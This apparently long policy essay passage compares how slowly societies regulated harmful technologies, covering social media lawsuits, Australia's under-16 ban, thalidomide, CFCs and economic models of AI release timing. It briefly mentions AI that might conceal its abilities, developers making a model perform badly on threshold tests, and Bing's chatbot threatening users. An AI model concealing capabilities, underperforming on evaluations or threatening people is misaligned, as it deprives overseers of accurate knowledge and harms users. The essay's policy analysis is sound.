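|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta, on harm to children | Jury verdict in March; Meta said it would appeal | $375 million from the jury; a later report gives a combined $942 million |
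| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in March; both companies appealed | $6 million |
| R.K.C., a test case due for trial in August | Settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube; claims against Meta withdrawn | Not reported |
| First school district chosen for trial | Settled with all the companies | Not reported |
| Nearly all US states and territories against Meta | Settled on 26 August | $17.1 billion to about $18 billion, depending on the report |
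| S.J. and K.D.B., a joint test case | Settled with all four companies by early November | Not reported |

*Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the figure of $942 million, and *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the lower figure for the states' settlement. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5 billion of the states' money depends on their reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. In October a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about misleading Facebook users over their data, and Meta said it would appeal.

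K.G.M.'s $6 million verdict is trivial for companies worth trillions of dollars, but thousands of similar suits are waiting, and 3,000 verdicts of that size would cost $18 billion, about as much as the states' settlement. Lawyers choose test cases partly because each verdict helps both sides estimate what the remaining claims are worth. In the states' settlement, Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers, which Congress had not gotten it to do.

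Regulation came late for K.G.M., who was a small child when she started using social media and 20 when the jury ruled. Money may pay for her treatment, and the changes to Instagram may protect children who join later, but neither can change her adolescence.

The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge refused to do so in June, Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. The objection has some merit, because a feed's power to hold a child's attention depends partly on what other people have posted there. If the higher courts decide that design and content cannot be separated, Section 230 could again block many of the pending suits.

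The Straits Times points out that a company that settles before trial keeps its executives off the witness stand and its internal documents out of public view. Meta settled with the states the day after the head of Instagram testified and before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to. A settlement may be the best outcome available to a plaintiff, but it deprives legislators and parents of much of what they would have learned from a trial.

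### The dispute over harm

A jury decides whether a company's negligence harmed one person, not whether social media has damaged teenagers in general, a question on which researchers still disagree.

Those who think social media has harmed teenagers' mental health, such as the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, point out that depression among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, when smartphones became common. Many other things changed in those years, so the timing alone is weak evidence. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin provide better evidence, using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. They compared the change in students' mental health after a college got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Access to Facebook worsened mental health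 by roughly a fifth as much as losing a job does. But the study covered college students using an early version of Facebook on computers, so the result may not apply to a 12-year-old watching short videos on a phone.

On the other side, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that the use of digital technology, including television and computer games as well as social media, explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026), Bilston, Brown and colleagues note that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations between social media and adolescents' mental health. Barnes and colleagues describe the evidence as largely correlational and often weak. Christopher Ferguson, a clinical psychologist quoted in Internazionale,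 sees a large gap between public belief and the data.

Social media could seriously harm a minority of teenagers even if its average effect is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lowers the wellbeing of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the bottom sixth, and does not affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which most researchers would call negligible, but in a country with 20 million teenagers, a million would be much worse off. The same small average could also come from a tiny effect on everyone, or from unhappy teenagers spending more time online, which would not be harm caused by social media.

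More than a decade of mass use did not settle whether social media harms teenagers, partly because nearly all of them used it. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 95% of Australians aged 13 to 15 had used at least one of eight services since January 2024. The few who do not use them probably differ in other ways, such as having stricter parents. Researchers studying low levels of lead also had trouble finding unexposed children. Experiments that pay people to give up an app for a month avoid this problem, but they cannot show what would happen if a teenager's friends gave it up too. The platforms hold the most detailed records of what each child saw and for how long.

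Facebook reached colleges at different times, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure its effects. Braghieri and his co-authors published their results only in 2022, far too late to influence how Facebook spread. Collingridge expected a technology's effects to be clear by the time it was hard to change, but the average effect of social media on teenagers was still in dispute after social media had become hard to change.

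Some harms of social media are clearer than its average effect. The editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites a study for the Australian government in which about 14% of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour and more than half had experienced cyberbullying. Legislators can reasonably act against these harms without deciding whether social media causes depression, but an age limit may not be the best way to do so.

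### Australia's minimum age

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 began with a plan announced in 2024 by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, according to CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. The national Parliament passed the Social Media Minimum Age Act on 29 November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts or risk fines of about A$50 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch whatever a platform shows without an account.

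eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* reported that companies had removed access to that many accounts in the first half of December. But one child can hold several accounts, and surveys of children suggested a smaller effect than this early figure did.

*Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave shortly before the law took effect with their answers about three months later.

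| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's self-reported wellbeing hardly changed. The most common reason they gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%), while 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly, so few needed elaborate tricks. The third row of the table may matter most in the long run, because many teenagers join a network mainly to be where their friends are, and staying away becomes easier if fewer of them believe that everybody is there.

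In a separate study, Barnes and colleagues surveyed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. They also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who differ little except in whether the law applies to them, and found no clear difference in daily use. But the sample was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Even the planned 450 participants would have given only an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 45 percentage points. The results are therefore evidence against a collapse in use, but they don't rule out a modest decline. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

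Three months is a short time to judge any law. University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the full effects may take years to emerge, and eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the law took effect. But time alone will not fix weak age checks, and in March 2026 eSafety began to focus its investigations on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia's High Court Hears Challenges to Under-16 Social Media Law* (2026) reports that in November the High Court began hearing two challenges to the law, including one from Reddit, which says the law limits political expression.

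Poor enforcement also makes the law's effects harder to study. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calls the law a "unique quasi-experimental" opportunity to study how social media affects young people, because it is supposed to remove a whole age group at once. Only about 4 children in 100 stopped using the restricted platforms altogether. If each of them gained half a standard deviation in wellbeing, which would be a large benefit, the average across all children would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 to detect. Researchers may therefore find no improvement because most children never stopped using the platforms.

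### Where the twenty years went

The harm has no agreed starting date, so the table below counts from September 2006, when Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over. Few teenagers used it heavily then, so the table somewhat overstates the recognition lag.

| Lag | American courts | Australian Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 2006 to the Surgeon General's advisory in 2023: about 17 years | 2006 to the South Australian plan in 2024: about 18 years |
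| Decision | 2023 to the first verdicts in March 2026: about 3 years | Less than a year |
| Implementation | Begun with the states' settlement of August 2026; appeals pending | A year before the law took effect, and still incomplete |
| Effect | Too early to measure | Too early to measure |

Recognition took most of the time in both countries, as it did with leaded petrol. It is also the least certain entry, since an official who says safety is unproven has accepted less than one who says the harm is real. Someone who doubts the harm might say the long delay was reasonable, and the evidence on the average effect does not rule that out.

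Australia's parliament set a minimum age for social media within a year of the first proposal, more than ten times faster than the average American workplace safety standard is issued. The law did not bring control as quickly, because it left platforms to choose their own methods of checking ages and much of the delay moved into implementation. Other governments are nevertheless following Australia. Flew (2026), in *Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Restrictions and the Policy Cycle*, counted five other countries with similar limits by July 2026 and at least 24 considering them.

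Australia's next law would intervene earlier. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, says it will cover games and AI chatbots as well as social media. Platforms will have to assess their risks every year and notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, including potentially addictive features. Australians will also be able to sue a platform directly for breaching the duty. This could shorten the recognition lag, because a company usually knows about its new features long before anyone else does, but the company still has to recognise a risk before it can report it. Industry groups object that the law is too vague to follow, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), and it will not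 take effect until late 2027.

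## Technologies that were controlled early

Critics of slow regulation naturally write about slow cases, such as leaded petrol, derivatives and social media. In four other cases, officials, scientists or diplomats acted before most of the harm they feared had happened.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drugmaker Richardson-Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women abroad were taking for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she and a handful of colleagues held out until November 1961, while people in more than 20 countries could buy the drug. That month the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced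 a wave of severe birth defects to thalidomide, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application.

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, where some doctors had handed out trial samples. The United States had more than three times as many people as West Germany, so at the German rate about 8,000 American babies would have been affected.

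Kelsey could take the third of the four steps, acting before the harm, because American law already required approval for new drugs. The FDA had limited powers then, but it could refuse a drug over safety concerns, as Global Health NOW explains, so Kelsey did not have to prove harm as the critics of leaded petrol did. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it "a stroke of luck" that the application landed on her desk.

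### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a pioneer of this recombinant DNA technique, publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments, and they largely did. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

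The first two steps were easy here because the people who gave the warning were also the ones who had to accept it. There were few laboratories to persuade, and a funder could withdraw money from any that refused. The pause also cost little, because hardly anyone had sales to lose in 1974. Genentech, the best-known early company to use the technique, opened only in 1976.

The case shows that researchers will sometimes stop work because they suspect it is dangerous. It does not show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because the feared disaster may never have been possible. The institutes relaxed their guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated.

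### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the upper atmosphere and releasing chlorine there. Chlorine destroys ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

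The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps at little cost. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and as industrial solvents, and world production was growing again by the mid-1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether.

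The Antarctic discovery helped with the second step because it gave officials something they could see on a map. Substitutes helped with the third step because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell them, so it had less reason to fight controls than the makers of leaded petrol had. The fourth step has worked slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

Thirteen years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting them, and writers disagree about whether that was early. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) includes CFCs among hazards on which governments might have acted sooner. But *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), according to a review in The Scientist, counts the American handling of ozone among five cases that showed "a surprisingly intelligent process".

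### Blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the ban took effect in 1998. A Chinese manufacturer was already advertising such a weapon, but no army depended on them. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against them for years.

The third step succeeded here because governments shared an interest in protecting their own soldiers from being blinded, and the ban required them to give up little. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so they lost only a weapon that few of their generals wanted. Because armies might have neglected these weapons anyway, it is hard to know how much blindness the treaty prevented.

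### Comparisons across many technologies

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson separates the knowledge a society needs to understand a risk and its causes from the legal, technical and political means it needs to reduce that risk. He calls these knowledge conditions and control conditions. He then describes three kinds of issue that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have found hard.

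| Kind of issue | Examples | Why control was easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Exhaust from a new engine | People already understood the pollutants and had rules for them |
| Complex systems with built-in precaution | Nuclear power, airlines | A few expert operators ran them, and almost everyone accepted strict safety |
| Research that might cause extreme harm | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Nobody could measure the risk, but funders could stop the work |
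| Newly discovered kind of harm | Smog, loss of ozone | Experts disagreed at first, and industries already relied on the product |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Nobody could predict the responses, and rules would restrict personal freedom |
| Loosely defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology | One name covers many activities, so rules miss their target |

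Nuclear power is the most surprising of the successes, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma at its worst. Parson notes that the 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually kill about 4,000 through cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. He attributes nuclear power's safety record to backup systems, a small number of competent operators, and a danger so widely feared that nobody opposed strict control in principle. He admits that a few decades without a worse accident may be too short a time to judge the risk of rare disasters.

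He is even more cautious about research with extreme risks. Physicists assessed whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth, then went ahead, and the Earth survived. They may have judged the risk correctly or gambled and won.

Parson picked his examples to illustrate an argument and sorted them into categories after he knew how they had turned out. He says his six categories overlap and do not cover everything. His study therefore suggests why control succeeds, but it cannot show how often it does, or how well his categories would predict outcomes that are not yet known.

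The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* have the opposite slant. Most of their histories, including that of leaded petrol, are "false negatives", in which people had a warning and did nothing. The editor of the second volume (2013) chose its topics with his team and an advisory board. The editors set out to learn from failures, not to measure how common they were, so the volumes don't show that governments nearly always act late.

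While preparing the first volume, the editors also asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. For a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for such cases themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later scientific evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk was not real.

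Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms qualified as false alarms. In 28 others the danger was real, and in 32 the science was still unsettled. In another 11, governments had never regulated the alleged hazard. In 7 the critics had considered only part of the risk, and in 6 the actual or proposed regulation raised a trade-off between two risks. The ozone layer was one of the alleged false alarms in which the danger was real.

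The share of false alarms on the list, 4 in 88, doesn't measure how often precautionary rules are unnecessary, because the list contains only complaints about regulation and so leaves out rules that nobody complained about. Among the cases classed as either real dangers (28) or false alarms (4), one in eight was a false alarm. Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that false alarms are rare.

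One of the four was a failure because officials acted quickly without knowing enough about the threat. In January 1976 soldiers at an American army base caught a new strain of swine flu. By March President Ford had decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about four months after the outbreak Congress had funded the program. The epidemic never came. The government stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people, because a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease seemed to be striking about one recipient in every 100,000 to 200,000. Officials can therefore move quickly when they have the money, the authority and a shared fear, even if the warning is wrong.

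Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has compiled a preliminary list of about 160 technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many of the cases need more study. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they pursued or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up "death dust" weapons, which would have spread radioactive material, and treaties ended American attempts to use the weather as a weapon. He thinks such cases are easy to miss because people remember only the weapons that armies built.

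Cases where a technology was abandoned or delayed are good evidence against the belief that people always build whatever they can, but weaker evidence about regulators, because the reasons vary so much. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and bureaucratic quarrels delayed India's nuclear weapons. Dropping a technology because it was a bad idea does not necessarily show restraint. Maas recognises this difficulty but suspects that historians more often make the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

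He also favours including unusual cases. *No True Scotland* argues that historians studying how technology develops should not exclude premodern societies, partly because records survive unevenly. It mentions gigantic wooden towers near modern Peshawar that lightning repeatedly burned down. Including such cases helps people discover what is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how often something happens.

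### How frontier AI compares

| Condition that helped | Where it helped | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The law already required approval | Thalidomide | Absent in the United States, where developers may release a model without it |
| Few organisations to control | Recombinant DNA, nuclear power | Present for training, which only a few companies can afford, but not for running a published model |
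| A rule could name its target | CFCs, blinding lasers | Weak, because no formula or single purpose identifies a dangerous model |
| A cheap substitute | CFCs in spray cans | Partial, because older or narrower models can do many of the same jobs |
| A visible signal | The Antarctic ozone loss | Uncertain, because accidents would be visible but a hidden ability would not |
| A shared interest | Blinding lasers | Mixed, because every government would lose from a catastrophe but each wants the advantages of AI |
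| Nobody depended on it yet | Blinding lasers | Disappearing as companies build models into their work |

The strongest reason for optimism is that there are few frontier developers. A regulator could inspect them as it inspects nuclear power stations, and their own researchers can raise the alarm, as Berg did. Public fear may also help, since fear of radiation made strict rules politically easy. Police and security agencies also already understand some of the dangers from AI, such as fraud and computer break-ins, even if a model makes these crimes easier.

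Commercial incentives make AI harder to restrain than the table suggests. Maas found that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it earned anything, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and he judged these features weak or absent in AI. A half-finished nuclear-powered aircraft is useless, but each generation of AI models can earn money to fund the next. Berg's colleagues gave up some months of experiments, whereas an AI company that paused could lose customers to a rival that did not.

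Some of the feared harms are also new. No earlier technology could pursue its own goals or conceal its abilities, so regulators have no established test for that danger, just as they had none for ozone loss in 1974. Frontier AI therefore resembles nuclear power in who controls it, and CFCs before 1985 in how little people know about its worst effects. But nuclear operators needed a licence from the beginning, and American developers of frontier models do not need one.

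### Why there is no base rate

Nobody can calculate what share of dangerous technologies governments controlled in time from the existing collections of cases, because their editors chose cases with the outcome in mind. Suppose governments controlled 100 of 200 dangerous technologies in time, and historians wrote about 60 of the failures but only 10 of the successes. A reader would find 70 cases and conclude that governments succeed one time in seven. Collections of cases of restraint have the opposite bias. For example, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes only cases in which somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not, so it leaves out everyone who gave in to such an incentive.

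A careful count also needs a definition of "in time". The response to ozone depletion would be a success if the standard were avoiding a global disaster, but a failure if it were acting soon after the first credible warning. Successes are also hard to confirm, because when officials stop a technology early, people may never learn whether it was dangerous. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries sold it and Americans could see the harm it caused.

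To get a usable sample, researchers would have to start from technologies and choose them before looking up what became of them. They could list every type of industrial chemical, medical device and weapon that companies or armies first developed between 1945 and 1985, including abandoned projects, and draw several hundred at random. One group would judge how dangerous each had been. Another, working separately, would record any warnings and the official response, using definitions fixed in advance. Starting from warnings would be easier, but it would leave out technologies that did harm before anyone warned about them, and so skip the first of the four steps.

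If the most confident sceptics relied only on trust in regulators, regulators would have to prevent at least 99.4% of catastrophes to justify that confidence. To be 95% sure that the success rate is that high, researchers would need about 500 dangerous technologies in a row without a failure, and leaded petrol was already a failure. A sceptic can reply that governments take more care when the stakes are higher, and nuclear power gives that reply some support. But a historical sample can't test it on disasters that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record them.

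## When waiting for evidence is the better choice

In 1976 President Ford could have ordered the swine flu vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread. Since the epidemic never came, nobody would have had a needless injection, and the government could still have used the vaccine if the virus had returned. But in a real epidemic, the injections would have started later and more people would have died. Accepting that risk makes sense when new information is likely to arrive in the meantime and could change the decision.

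In finance, a company holds a real option when it has the right, but no obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that legislators hold a similar option over AI. They can pass a law now or keep the power to do so until they see where problems arise. He therefore thinks waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between law and technology.

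His argument depends on laws being hard to undo, since a legislature that could quickly repeal a bad law would lose little by trying it. Laws often are hard to undo. For example, most of the workplace standards that OSHA adopted from industry in the early 1970s had not changed by 2012. But a technology can also be hard to undo, so legislators who wait in order to keep their options open may leave society with fewer options.

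### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow a new AI system that people could use for two years. There is a 0.9 probability that the system is safe, in which case it earns 10 a year. Otherwise it does 150 of harm as soon as people use it, and the regulator then withdraws it. (These are invented numbers.)

Releasing the system now has expected earnings of 18 and causes expected harm of 15, so it is worth 3. Testing it in the first year and releasing it in the second only if it is safe is worth 9. Waiting gives up 9 in expected earnings but avoids 15 in expected harm, so the option to wait adds 6.

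| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release now | 18 − 15 | 3 |
| Test for a year with a perfect test | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Test for a year with a test that misses 40% of dangerous systems | 9 − 6 | 3 |
| Release to 5% of users for a year, if harm grows with scale | 0.45 − 0.75 + 9 | 8.7 |
| Release to 5% of users for a year, if one copy can do all the harm | 0.45 − 15 + 9 | −5.55 |
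| Release now, if the harm is only 50 | 18 − 5 | 13 |

Real tests have a miss rate, m, the share of dangerous systems that they pass as safe. Testing is then worth 9 − 15m, so it beats immediate release only if m is below 0.4. With a worse test, the regulator gives up a year of use and still releases more than 40% of the dangerous systems.

The two rows for a 5% release assume that any danger becomes apparent during the trial. If harm grows with the number of users, the trial is worth 8.7, which is better than a laboratory test that misses more than 2% of dangerous systems. But if a single copy can do all the harm, for example by helping someone to release a virus, the trial is worse than never releasing the system, because it exposes society to the whole danger and yields only a twentieth of the first year's benefit.

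When the harm is only 50, releasing now is worth 13 and testing is still worth 9. The two are equal at a harm of 90. Below that, the public does better if the system is released now and the regulator withdraws it if something goes wrong. This assumes that withdrawal works. If nobody could withdraw the system, and it did 50 of harm in both years, releasing it now would be worth only 8, and testing would be better.

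People who recommend waiting can mean delaying the product or delaying regulation. In the example, waiting means testing the product before its release. If legislators wait in a country where developers need no approval, the product goes on sale, as in the "release now" row. The same reasoning about options therefore supports Rinehart when the harm is 50 and can be stopped, and supports holding the product back when the harm is 150.

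### Three economic models

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Everyone learns about the danger simply because time passes, so each year without a disaster lowers their estimate of the risk.

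A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain is larger than

(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck with the technology) × (lifetime loss from being stuck).

If every sector could switch back from AI, there would be no reason for caution. If some cannot, society should adopt it gradually, starting with the sectors where misuse would do the least damage, and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

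Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly when a disaster would do great damage. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth increases the lifetime loss. At a discount rate of 5%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 33 if it grows by 2% a year and 100 if it grows by 4%. Rapid growth also makes a short delay less important, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy therefore has a reason to accept a slow start, provided the danger is real and hard to reverse.

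Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, regulators could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, which depend on their assumptions. They also measure damage in lost output, which is a poor measure of the harm of human extinction.

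In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) disputes the assumption that time alone brings knowledge, which he calls "lab learning". He assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use AI, and is more likely to show up with wider use. Under that assumption, regulators would learn nothing from a pause.

His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 per period, also does 50 of damage per period if it is harmful, and society values the second period at 90% of the first. A regulator who looked only at the first period would allow full adoption if the chance of harm were below 20%. Full adoption also reveals whether the harm is real, and counting the value of that knowledge raises the limit to about 32%, so even a fairly pessimistic regulator should release the system early. But if adoption is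 irreversible, the limit for full adoption falls to about 12%, and the regulator should allow only partial adoption when the chance of harm is somewhat higher than that.

Gans is persuasive about harms that depend on how millions of people behave, since no laboratory test could have shown what social media would do to a school. He mainly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats catastrophe as a worry about a different kind of AI. His case for early release is also consistent with starting small. His newspaper-style article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

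Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles quote this remark in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ask how a regulator should control that learning when developers are more optimistic than everyone else. In their model, a developer can first release a system to a limited group of users and withdraw it after the trial. Harm is proportional to the number of users.

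One option in the model is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. This works if developers and society agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system too widely. A tax on expected harm would have to depend on each developer's private beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. The best policy in the model instead limits the number of users directly. The regulator first allows full release or requires a limited trial, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always sell as many licences as the limit allows.

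Some regulators already work this way. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have copied the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic, which voluntarily restricted the release of its Claude Mythos system in April 2026. However, the best policy in their model depends on the regulator's own estimate of the risk, so a regulator that overestimates the risk would also block good systems.

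A limited trial is useful in their model because the early users put only themselves and a proportionate share of everyone else at risk. This is the situation behind the 8.7 in the example above, but a trial gives no protection in the −5.55 case. When nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should either allow the system or forbid it, because trial results would come too late to use.

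None of the three models includes regulatory lag. They assume the regulator acts as soon as bad news arrives, whereas OSHA took nearly eight years on average to issue a standard. A country that releases early to learn needs officials who can order a withdrawal within weeks and a system that can still be withdrawn. Without both, the calculation for reversible technology does not apply.

### The evidence dilemma

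*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations.

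The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but it adds the danger that a bad rule will become entrenched. In *A Moving Target*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act. He says its drafters began with rules for finished products, then added duties for general-purpose models as those became more important. These duties depended partly on how much computing power a developer used in training. Developers then found that they could improve a model by letting it compute for longer before answering, which a training threshold does not measure.

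Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI rules. He also objects to waiting for visible effects on jobs or safety, because a modest improvement could suddenly make a system dangerous after months of seeming just short of that point. He sees problems with solving this through a law that takes effect only when AI passes a stated threshold. A vague threshold would leave companies uncertain, while a precise one would tempt developers to make a model perform badly on the test. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing at first.

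Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They agree that early rules quickly become outdated. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, for example, was meant to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. But recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and giving officials suitable legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

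Such preparation resembles storing the vaccine. It costs taxpayers money, but developers can keep working, and officials would already have gotten through much of the delay in deciding and implementing when a warning came. But preparation keeps an option open only if nobody cancels it before the warning arrives, as Congress did when it took away the CFTC's power over private derivatives.

Winter and Bullock also reject the argument that even a small chance of extinction justifies strict rules now. They say that authoritarian states might continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or nuclear war. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a particular untested system is worth releasing this year. If an AI system could help prevent a pandemic, it could usually still do so after a few months of testing.

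### Whether waiting produces evidence

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became common during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent people from ever collecting it.

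Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Kehoe's defence of leaded petrol followed the same pattern. These cases show that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation, but Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the danger turned out to be real. By contrast, Ford's officials would have done well to ask for more evidence about swine flu. If someone benefits from a demand for evidence, that is a good reason to examine the demand closely, but it doesn't settle whether the existing evidence is good enough.

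Their better argument is that companies may hold evidence they don't share. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers warn companies against putting known dangers in writing, because a jury may later see the documents. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than other harms, and a disaster without precedent has left no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

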